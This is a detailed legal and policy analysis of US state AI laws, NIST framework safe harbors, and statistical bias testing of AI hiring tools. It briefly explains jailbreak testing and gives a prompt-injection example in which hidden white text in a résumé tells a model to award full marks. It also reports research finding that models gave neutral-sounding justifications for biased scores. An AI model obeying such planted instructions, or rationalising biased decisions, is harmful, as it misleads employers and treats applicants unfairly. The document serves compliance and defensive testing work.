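The last condition had a gap because the Act required developers only to supply the information for an impact assessment, not to write one. If the developer had not written one, the small firm had nothing to give its applicants and apparently kept the exemption. Small firms could therefore have ranked applicants with software that nobody had formally assessed.

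### What developers had to give deployers

The developer of a high-risk system had to give deployers, and other developers of the system, a statement of its reasonably foreseeable uses and of uses known to be harmful or inappropriate. It also had to provide documentation covering:

- the types of training data, in high-level summaries, and how the developer had checked its data sources for suitability and bias
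- the system's purpose, benefits, intended outputs and known or foreseeable limitations
- how the developer had evaluated performance and efforts to reduce algorithmic discrimination before supplying the system
- what it had done about foreseeable risks of discrimination
- how people should use and monitor the system, and how they should not use it

The developer also had to give deployers, "to the extent feasible", any other information they needed for an impact assessment, through documents such as model cards and dataset cards. A dataset card describes where a collection of data came from and what it contains.

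In the hiring example, the vendor had to give the employer all of this. But the vendor had not trained the model, so it could describe the training data only if the model maker had described it first. BSA had argued that a developer can describe the training data while the deployer sees how the system works in practice, which assumes that the company selling the system also trained it.

The bill as introduced would have closed part of this gap. From January 2026, makers of general-purpose models would have had to document their training and testing, including evaluation results, and update the documentation at least yearly. They would also have had to give deployers that planned to build the model into their own systems information about its capabilities and limitations, the origin and selection of its data, and the methods used to detect bias. Most models released under free and open-source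 licenses would have been exempt.

BSA asked legislators to remove this section because it regulated a kind of technology rather than risky uses of it. Legislators removed it to narrow the bill and address such concerns, according to Byte Back. Deployers may have lost less than the long list of documents suggests, because the section would have let model makers withhold anything confidential or proprietary.

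Without that section, the vendor's right to information from the model maker depended on whether the model was itself a high-risk system. If the model and the ranking software formed a single system, that system was high-risk in use, and the model maker, as one of its developers, would have owed the vendor documentation. If the vendor's product was a separate system, the model maker would have owed nothing under these provisions. The Act's wording does not settle which reading is correct, so a careful vendor would have needed to secure the information by contract.

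Developers could withhold trade secrets, information that other laws protected, and information whose disclosure would create a security risk for them. Earlier drafts had also protected "other confidential or proprietary information", but the final Act did not, so a vendor could not withhold its test results merely by marking them confidential. The vendor did not have to tell the employer what it had left out, whereas a deployer that withheld information from a consumer had to say so and give its reasons.

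Developers also had to disclose risks of algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general and to all known deployers and other developers of the affected system. They had 90 days to do so after their own testing showed that a system in use had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or after a deployer credibly reported that it had. BSA opposed this requirement in its testimony, arguing that one customer's discriminatory use of a system is often irrelevant to other customers. That is a fair point if the customer misused the system, but it is much less convincing if the bias comes from a model or set of instructions that all the customers share.

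### When a deployer became a developer

A deployer that substantially modified a system was also a developer. The clearest example was an employer that fine-tuned a model on its own past hiring decisions. The model could learn to repeat any discrimination in those decisions, so the employer had deliberately made a change that created a new and easily foreseeable risk. Fine-tuning a model to produce scores in a different format would probably not have made the employer a developer.

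Repurposing was harder to classify. Suppose the employer dropped the vendor and wrote its own instructions telling a general-purpose model to rank applicants. The better view is that the employer became a developer, although it could argue that it had not changed any AI system because it had not altered the model. The Act defined an AI system broadly enough to include the combination of model and instructions, and that combination created a risk of discrimination in hiring that did not exist before.

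A marked-up copy of the Act, available from the Colorado General Assembly, shows proposed changes that would have dealt expressly with repurposing. A company that intentionally gave an ordinary system a purpose that made it high-risk would have counted as substantially modifying it. The company would have been a developer only if it also made a system publicly available, and it would have been responsible only for the risk it introduced and the information it held. A company that only supplied a general-purpose model would no longer have been a developer, because the definition covered only systems designed or modified for consequential decisions. These changes would have protected model makers and made the vendor responsible for turning the model into a hiring tool, but they would not have helped the vendor find out how the maker had trained or tested the model.

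Under the enacted text, becoming a developer would have added little paperwork for an employer that kept the tool to itself. A company that was both developer and deployer had to produce the developer's documentation only if it supplied the system to an unaffiliated deployer. A hotel chain that built a ranking tool and shared it with independently owned hotels, for example, would have had to give those hotels the full set of documents. The main change for the employer was in what it had to report to the attorney general. As a deployer, it had to report any discovery that the system had caused algorithmic discrimination. As a developer, it also had to report test results showing that discrimination was reasonably likely to have occurred.

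## Following the NIST framework as a legal defense, 2024 to 2026

Colorado and Texas both passed laws that offered some protection from liability to companies that followed a recognized method of managing AI risk. Both laws named a method from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. Lawyers often call this protection a safe harbor, but the term covers several legal devices that work differently. Colorado repealed its version before any company could use it. The Texas version has been in force since 1 January 2026.

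### What the framework contains

In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to produce the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released in January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and meant for organizations of any size, in any sector. It treats a trustworthy system as, among other things, reliable, secure, explainable and fair, with harmful bias under control.

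The core of the framework has four functions. For the employer in the hiring example, they could work as follows:

- *Govern.* The organization sets its policies and decides who is responsible. The employer might give one manager the authority to switch off the ranking software.
- *Map.* It works out what the system is for, where people use it and whom it could harm. The employer would record that the recruiter reads only about fifty of 1,000 applications, so a low score usually ends an application.
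- *Measure.* It tests for the risks and tracks them. The employer might score the same résumés under different names.
- *Manage.* It decides which risks to deal with first and acts on them. If the scores changed with the names, the employer might rewrite the instructions or stop using the tool.

The framework's Govern function applies throughout the organization, while a company can apply the other three (Map, Measure and Manage) to a single system. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, but it does not set the level of risk that a company may accept. Two employers could both follow the framework and find the same gap between groups in a tool's results, and one might drop the tool while the other kept it.

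In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) for models that produce text, images and other content. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the profile helps organizations identify risks particular to these models and proposes actions that fit their goals and priorities. It therefore suits the employer's situation better than the main framework but, like that framework, sets no threshold for compliance.

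The main alternative is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets these requirements, which makes conformity easier to show than with NIST's guidance. But the certificate covers the organization's management system and does not establish that a particular hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

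As of late 2026, NIST is revising the main framework but has not published a new version. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's summary of that instruction does not mention the framework's material on harmful bias, so it is unclear how much of that material will change. NIST still lists the 2024 version of its Generative AI Profile. In April 2026 the agency published a concept note for a separate profile on critical infrastructure, which would have little bearing on hiring or housing.

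The revision matters legally because both states referred to the latest version of the NIST document they named. A Texas company's program could qualify today but need changes once NIST updates the profile. Renaming the framework or the profile could cause a smaller problem, because a company might have to argue that the new document is the latest version of the old one, though a court would probably agree. NIST's main page on AI, as modified on 30 September 2026, has the heading *Super intelligence* but still lists the framework under its old name.

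### Three protections in Colorado's 2024 Act

The 2024 Act used recognized frameworks in three ways, and the legal effect was different each time.

| Protection | Who could use it | What the company had to do | Role of the NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for judging a risk management program | Deployers | Run a program that was reasonable in light of a recognized framework and the company's circumstances | One of several accepted frameworks |
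| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Developers and deployers | Comply with the Act's section on its role and with the attorney general's rules | None for developers; indirect for most deployers, through the program |
| Affirmative defense | Anyone the attorney general sued under the Act | Find and cure the violation by a listed means, and otherwise follow a recognized framework | Named together with ISO/IEC 42001 |

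The Colorado General Assembly required a deployer's program to be reasonable "considering" the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, another recognized framework at least as strict as the Act, or one that the attorney general designated. Reasonableness also depended on the company's size and complexity, the nature of its AI systems, and the sensitivity and volume of its data. An employer with 200 staff and one ranking tool could therefore have run a lighter program than a national bank. Adopting all of NIST's suggestions would have been neither necessary nor sufficient to make a program reasonable.

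Complying with the statute created a presumption of reasonable care, which the attorney general could rebut with evidence. The hiring vendor could have qualified for the presumption without following the NIST framework, because the section on developers did not mention any framework. A deployer small enough to be exempt from the risk management program could have done the same. But an employer that followed the NIST framework fully and forgot to notify applicants would have lost the presumption.

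The drafting was also circular. To earn the presumption, a company had to comply with "this section", which included the duty of reasonable care itself. Read literally, the section required a company to show that it had used reasonable care before a court would presume that it had. A court would probably have looked only at the specific duties, such as the assessment and the notices. The attorney general could then have rebutted the presumption by showing, for example, that an employer had recorded a wide gap between groups of applicants and made only a token effort to reduce it.

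An affirmative defense is a ground for escaping liability that the accused company must prove. Under the 2024 Act, the company had to have discovered and cured the violation as a result of feedback it encouraged from deployers or users, an internal review, or adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or behave badly). It also had to be following a recognized framework in other respects.

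If the employer's yearly review had found that the ranking tool marked down graduates of women's colleges, and the employer had corrected the instructions and rescored the applicants, it would have had a good argument that it met the first condition. If a newspaper had found the problem first, the defense would probably have failed, unless the employer could present the story as feedback it had encouraged. The Act did not define a cure or set a deadline for one. If the employer had already filled the job, correcting the instructions would have helped only later applicants.

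The Act let a company use either the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 for its risk management program, but the framework condition for the defense listed NIST "and" ISO/IEC 42001 as a single option. Read literally, this required a company that relied on NIST for the defense to meet the international standard too. The company could have argued that NIST's framework qualified alone under the next option, which accepted "another" recognized framework of equal strictness, but "another" suggests a framework not already named. The attorney general could have resolved this drafting problem by designating NIST's framework by itself.

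The presumption and the defense applied only when the attorney general sued under the Act. A rejected applicant who sued under civil rights law would have faced neither. The employer could therefore have won against the attorney general and still lost a discrimination case over the same rejections.

The 2026 Act removed the NIST protection, so from 1 January 2027 a company that breaks Colorado's new law will have no statutory defense based on following the framework. Its records may still be useful as evidence of what it knew and did.

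### The defense in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) covers developers and deployers, and only the state attorney general can sue under it. It bans developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) describes this higher standard and the law's "several safe harbors" as part of an attempt to be friendlier to innovation than other AI laws.

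Under the main defense, a court may not hold a company liable if the company discovers a violation through any of the following:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes that a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the company "substantially complies" with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework

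The requirement to comply with a framework applies only to the last item, internal review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* interprets the defense the same way. An employer that finds a violation through adversarial testing can use the defense without having consulted NIST's work, but one that finds the same violation in an internal review must show substantial compliance. This gives companies a reason to describe their checks as tests. The law defines neither testing nor internal review, and a yearly comparison of how many men and women reached the interview stage could reasonably count as either.

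It also does not define substantial compliance, which is hard to apply to a set of suggestions. Counting the suggestions an employer adopted would be a poor measure, because the employer could adopt most of them and leave out those on bias. The employer would have a stronger case if it showed that it had considered each risk relevant to hiring, recorded why it chose some actions and rejected others, and carried out the ones it chose.

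The Generative AI Profile suits companies that use language models. Much of it would be irrelevant to a lender with a simple statistical model, but NIST's main framework would probably qualify as another recognized framework that the lender could follow instead.

Unlike Colorado's defense, the Texas one does not mention a cure. On a literal reading, a company could find a violation, continue it and still escape liability, though a court might well reject that reading. A separate provision encourages companies to fix problems by requiring the attorney general to notify a company of an alleged violation and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general cannot sue if, within that time, the company cures the violation, documents the cure and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise the company faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000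 for each one the court finds uncurable. A continuing violation can bring a penalty of up to $40,000 a day.

The 60-day period for fixing violations reduces the legal value of following the NIST framework, because a company that fixes a violation in that time can avoid a lawsuit whether or not it has a risk management program. The framework matters most when the company cannot fix the violation and found it through an internal review.

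The intent standard narrows the defense further. If a hiring manager tells the model to mark down applicants over fifty, the employer may have violated the Act, and the defense could help if the employer later discovers the instruction. If the model marks down older applicants without being told to, the employer probably has not violated the Act, even if a test shows a large gap between age groups. Other discrimination laws may still apply, and the Texas defense does not extend to them. For most accidental bias, the Act's definition of discrimination therefore protects a company in Texas more than the NIST provision does.

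The Act also protects a company if "another person" uses an AI system affiliated with the company in a prohibited way. This helps businesses further up the supply chain. If the employer alone wrote the instruction about age, the vendor and the model maker could both argue that they are not liable, even if they had not followed any framework.

Like Colorado's 2024 Act, the Texas law contains a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, but a company does not have to do anything to qualify for it. The presumption may have little effect, because the chapter that contains it does not otherwise mention a duty of reasonable care.

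### What the Texas attorney general may demand

HB 149 does not generally require private deployers to make impact assessments, but if someone complains through the attorney general's website, the attorney general may demand that the company explain the system. The demand can cover most of what Colorado's 2024 Act required in an assessment, including the system's purpose, outputs, performance metrics and monitoring, but not the analysis of discrimination risks or the measures to inform consumers. The attorney general may also ask what type of data was used to program or train the system, and request any other relevant documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

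The employer in the hiring example might struggle to describe the training data, because its vendor did not train the model. The Texas list is not generally limited to what a company reasonably knows. The employer's best honest answer is probably that it asked its vendor and could not find out, which would look much better than admitting that nobody had asked.

An employer that had worked through NIST's map and measure functions would already have many of the answers the Texas attorney general might ask for in an investigation. This may be the framework's main practical benefit in Texas, since the attorney general can investigate many more companies than will ever need a defense.

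Investigations under this power depend on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a ranking tool they do not know about. HB 149 requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose their use of AI in some situations, but it does not require ordinary private employers to do so.

Texas also has a privacy law that provides for data protection assessments. HB 149 amended that law's section on processors but kept their duty to give controllers the information needed for those assessments.

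### Outside verification in California

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which concerns outside organizations that check AI systems. The law gives companies that hire these organizations neither immunity nor a presumption in their favor.

The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk. The company under review may pay for the work, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Companies do not have to hire one of these organizations, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill alongside AB 1405, a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

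SB 813 has one provision on lawsuits. If someone claims an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A landlord accused of using a discriminatory scoring tool could present such an audit as evidence of care, but the court could still find against the landlord.

An earlier version of the bill would have given developers much more protection. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had used reasonable care if its product was certified at the time of the injury. The plaintiff would have had to rebut that presumption.

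The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed even the weaker provision. In a letter of 25 August, it objected that the bill did not specify who identifies a standard, by what process, or how a court should decide whether the standard fits the case. It also predicted that companies would feel pressure to buy audits defensively, and asked legislators to state that the lack of an audit could not be used to establish negligence. The enacted text omits that statement. It rules out liability based solely on failure to meet a standard, but leaves open whether a plaintiff could use the lack of an audit as evidence alongside other facts.

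SB 813 also leaves open whether NIST's framework will have any role. The law doesn't name the framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the agency could draw on either because it must consider existing government and international standards when it sets its criteria.

### Whether following a process shows that a system is fair

Supporters of naming a framework in law argue that doing so gives companies a clear target without locking in technical rules that soon go out of date. The Business Software Alliance supports requiring companies with high-risk AI to run risk management programs and conduct impact assessments, and it recommends NIST's framework as one way to build such a program. It argues that a repeatable process suits fast-changing technology better than traditional compliance, and that common national and international standards are clearer for companies that operate across borders. A vendor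 that sells the same hiring software in every state would save work if it could build one program instead of fifty.

Following the NIST framework brings real savings, but it is easy to overstate how much legal certainty it provides. BSA's complaint about California was that a court could not tell which standards counted. NIST's framework avoids that problem because a statute can name it and anyone can read it. But the framework does not settle how much of it a company must follow, so a court would still have to decide.

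The main objection is that a company can follow a careful process and still treat people unfairly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) recounts an old example, in which American Airlines ran a flight booking program that other airlines also used. An audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of searches even if they were longer or more expensive. American's president told Congress that this preference was the competitive reason for building the system. The program was working as intended, so American could have documented its purpose accurately and measured its performance without removing the unfairness.

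The committee's more recent examples show the value of examining results. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, rated Black people as higher risks than comparable white people. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the company's photo-cropping tool favored white faces over Black ones and women over men, and the company later confirmed the problem. In both cases outsiders found the disparity by studying the system's output. These cases are good evidence that a company's account of its own process is no substitute for comparing outcomes between groups. They do not prove that a framework would have failed, since NIST's measure function also calls for testing.

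Conformity with the NIST framework is also hard to prove because the framework has no pass mark. An employer can produce policies, minutes and test reports, but the other side can nearly always point to a suggestion the employer did not follow. Outside auditors could help settle such disputes. However, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups described the field of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing an audit bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. If they are right, outsiders will also find it difficult to check a company's claim to have followed the framework.

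Colorado's affirmative defense partly answered the objection about outcomes because it required a company to find and correct an actual violation as well as follow a framework. This rewarded companies for looking for discrimination, whereas a defense based on conformity alone would have rewarded them mainly for keeping good records. The Texas defense also rewards companies for looking, but it does not require them to correct what they find, which was the part of Colorado's defense that helped the people affected most. Both defenses depend on a company's ability to detect a problem, and a red-team exercise or bias test can miss discrimination that it was not designed to find.

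## Adversarial testing and bias testing as evidence

No state has set a score that an AI system must reach in a red-team exercise. Colorado's repealed defense mentioned adversarial testing and the Texas defense still does, but only as one way for a company to discover a violation. A company must still persuade a regulator or court that its test results bear on the complaint against it. Suppose a rejected applicant alleges that the ranking software in the hiring example marks down older people. The employer needs results from a test that checked that software for age bias, using the language model and instructions in place at the time. A test of an earlier model, or one that covered only race and sex, would help much less.

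### Why a jailbreak test says little about discrimination

In a jailbreak test, testers write prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. They usually report the share of attempts that worked. Anyone can recognize a success from the answer alone, because the model should clearly have refused.

A hiring model can discriminate without an attacker, while scoring ordinary résumés for an employer. Detecting this requires comparing the scores of similar applicants from different groups, because one applicant's score is not evidence of bias by itself. Testing whether a model resists jailbreaks doesn't show whether it scores applicants evenly. For example, a model could resist every jailbreak and still score women lower than men.

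Some adversarial tests are more relevant. An applicant might hide a line of white text in a résumé telling the model to award full marks. A vendor should test for that, though the result concerns cheating more than discrimination. Testers can also look for bias directly by varying the job description and instructions until changing an applicant's name changes the score. This can reveal a problem, but it can't show how many applicants were affected, because the testers looked for the worst conditions.

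### Comparing selection rates

Most bias tests in employment compare how often an employer selects people from different groups. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires this comparison every year for tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this description if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. If the employer in the hiring example also recruited in New York City, its ranking software would probably qualify, because a low score alone keeps most applicants from reaching the recruiter.

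The employer must hire an independent auditor, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the auditor of a tool that selects people must report the share selected in each sex and racial or ethnic group, and in each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor must report the share of each group scoring above the median. Dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate gives the "impact ratio". The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply.

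The usual standard for judging the ratio is the four-fifths guideline, under which federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (substantially worse results for a group). However, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb".

Suppose a tool recommends 120 of 400 applicants from one group and 42 of 200 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, which is below the guideline. A gap can also arise by chance, particularly when there are few applicants. To check for this, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a z-test that starts from the selection rate for both groups together. Here that is 162 of 600, or 27%:

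z = (0.30 − 0.21) ÷ √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/400 + 1/200)) = 0.09 ÷ 0.0384 ≈ 2.3

The usual threshold is 1.96. Above it, a gap this large would appear less than 5% of the time if both groups had the same chance of selection. The tool therefore fails the guideline, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

If the tool had instead recommended 12 of 40 applicants in one group and 4 of 20 in the other, the ratio would be slightly worse, at 0.67, but z would be only about 0.8. An employer that hires a few people a year may never get a clear answer from its own records.

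A ratio of 0.70 does not prove that the employer broke the law. For example, fewer applicants in the second group may hold a license that the job requires. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), an apparently neutral system that hurts a protected group is unlawful under the disparate impact test unless it serves a substantial and important interest and could not be designed to discriminate less. An employer with a low ratio should expect to have to show that its tool meets both conditions.

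New York's method for scores works poorly for the ranking software. Suppose 1,000 applicants are split evenly between two groups, and 250 from each group score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. If 40 of those come from the first group and 10 from the second, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.25.

Combining results from different jobs can also hide a gap. A tool might select 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 50 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women for another. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is below four-fifths for each job, with women selected less often for the first and men for the second, but the combined ratio is 1.

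Bommasani and colleagues found gaps of this kind in real hiring data. They studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, screened between 2018 and 2022 by the vendor pymetrics, whose models scored how applicants played online games. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested each position separately and corrected for the number of tests, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, so the true figures could be higher or lower. These were not language models, but an employer using any tool can miss gaps at individual positions if it checks only the overall ratio.

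### Paired applications

In a paired test, the tester keeps the résumé the same and changes only a signal of group membership, usually the name. Suppose an employer runs 2,000 résumés through its tool twice, under two names that suggest different groups:

| | Recommended under second name | Not recommended under second name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended under first name | 510 | 90 | 600 |
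| Not recommended under first name | 60 | 1,340 | 1,400 |
| Total | 570 | 1,430 | 2,000 |

The rates are 30% and 28.5%, and the ratio is 0.95, comfortably above four-fifths. But the name is the only difference within each pair, so the employer can detect a much smaller effect. In 1,850 pairs the result was the same under both names, and those pairs do not help to show which name does better. McNemar's test uses only the other 150:

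chi-squared = (90 − 60)² ÷ (90 + 60) = 900 ÷ 150 = 6.0

If the name made no difference, the 150 pairs should split about evenly, and a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, as a small correction, which gives 5.6 and the same conclusion. If the employer treated the two sets of results as coming from unrelated applicants and used the z-test from the first example, z would be only about 1.0 and the test would miss the effect. Pairing removes the differences between résumés, which are much larger than the effect of changing the name.

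Comparing selection rates among real applicants can catch a tool that lowers scores for gaps in employment, if one group has more gaps. A paired test, which changes only the name on a résumé, would miss this because both versions have the same gaps. But it can catch a penalty for the name itself, even when overall selection rates are equal because applicants from the disfavored group are better qualified on average. In court, unequal selection rates would mainly support a claim of disparate impact, while a result that changes with the name is closer to evidence of different treatment.

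An effect of 1.5 percentage points may look trivial. Over 100,000 applications from the disfavored group, it would mean about 1,500 fewer recommendations.

### What researchers have found in language models

In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported a paired test of employers in which fictitious applicants with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers later tried the method on language models, with conflicting results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of these studies. In 2024, for example, An and colleagues found that models favored White over Hispanic applicants in hiring emails, while Wang and colleagues found a bias against men in résumé scoring.

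Differences in prompts may explain some of the conflict. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash résumés that differed in signals of race or sex, along with instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed very little bias. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favored Black over White candidates and women over men.

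This is a serious problem for the employer in the hiring example. Its vendor may have tested the ranking software with a generic job description and found no bias. The employer then adds its own description of the job and the company, the kind of detail that led to biased results in this experiment.

Removing names from résumés does not fully prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks took anonymized résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or Georgetown or Emory. The models could infer race from the college and became biased. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications for the biased decisions, so the short explanation given with each score is poor evidence of fairness.

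The researchers found a remedy that worked better than instructions. They identified patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex and neutralized them, which usually cut the gaps to under 1%. But this requires access to the model's internals, which a company using someone else's model through an online service normally does not have.

Results also vary between models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of candidates for entry-level jobs, identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. It chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in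 443. The later models either showed no significant gap or favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while most of the later models favored women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex.

These results do not show that the problem is nearly solved. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same short prompt, and Karvonen and Marks had shown that bias can be absent with such prompts and appear with realistic ones. The claim that the bias has reversed direction also depends on a single model from 2023. The differences among newer models are better supported. Meta released two Llama models within a few months of each other, and the smaller had a racial gap of 3.01 points while the larger had no significant gap. A vendor that switches models therefore cannot rely on its old test results. Bias that favors a group that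 has historically faced discrimination does not help an employer either, since, as Gao and colleagues point out, a preference in either direction fails the requirement of equal treatment.

The result of a bias test may depend on what the employer asks the model to produce. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. They told five models to act as a recruiter or a senior HR expert, estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation. The average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in every combination of model and role. Management jobs were only slightly more common among the suggestions for the male versions.

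Part of that salary gap came from adjectives and phrases that the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They therefore tested another 300 résumés, using the same descriptions in both versions. The male name, title and pronouns alone still raised the salary in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. The salary result is the opposite of Gao and colleagues' finding on interviews, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and prompts. Still, an employer that uses one tool both to choose interviewees and to suggest pay should test both outputs.

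Including any name at all may also change the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. With a male or female name rather than none, one Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score, while a Claude model gave a well-qualified candidate a higher score. An employer that removes names from some applications but not others could therefore create a difference in scores unrelated to race or sex.

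Given these results, the most informative paired test uses the deployer's own instructions, job descriptions and past résumés, with the same model version and cutoff the deployer uses. For the ranking software, the deployer would count how often changing an applicant's name moves that applicant into or out of the top fifty. A model maker cannot run this test because it has none of those materials.

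An employer also cannot count on its recruiters to correct a biased tool. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that preferred candidates of certain races. Even when the AI was only moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

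### How companies have complied with Local Law 144

New York's law has produced few public audits. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies reportedly use software to track applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. Wright and colleagues, who had found 13 audit reports in an earlier search, called this "null compliance".

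The published audits have serious weaknesses as evidence. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results had no connection to the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found different employers posting what appeared to be the same results.

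Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues measured how much it could matter by working out the extremes. If *n* known applicants from a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between these limits:

s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

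In the first worked example, the tool selected 42 of 200 applicants from the second group. If another 100 applicants had not stated their group and all belonged to the second, its selection rate could be as low as 14% (42 ÷ 300) or as high as 47% (142 ÷ 300). The impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.47 to 1.58. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure falls to 28%. Even without adjusting for missing applicants, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8.

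*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not specify how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same software and publish figures that are hard to compare.

The city has done little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" after auditing the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and DLA Piper warns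 employers that enforcement may become stricter.

### What California and Illinois expect of employers

California has made testing part of the evidence in discrimination cases without prescribing a method. The state Civil Rights Council's employment rules on automated decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They are separate from the privacy rules that require risk assessments. The council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents them as clarifying how existing discrimination law applies to AI.

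The rules forbid employers from using a system that discriminates on a protected basis. Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025) explains that the evidence relevant to both a discrimination claim and an available defense includes the quality, recency and scope of any anti-bias testing, the results, and the employer's response to them.

Lawyers Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, list anti-bias testing among the things California's rules "require". That seems too strong, since the rules make evidence of testing relevant but don't order a company to produce it. The title of Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* describes the effect better. An employer may legally skip the test, but it will then have no results to offer if an applicant sues.

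For the ranking software, a vendor's test of an earlier model would be weak on recency. A test that compared only men and women would be weak on scope if the applicant complained about age. After finding an impact ratio of 0.70, the employer would be in a much better position if it had rewritten the instructions and tested again than if it had filed the report and changed nothing.

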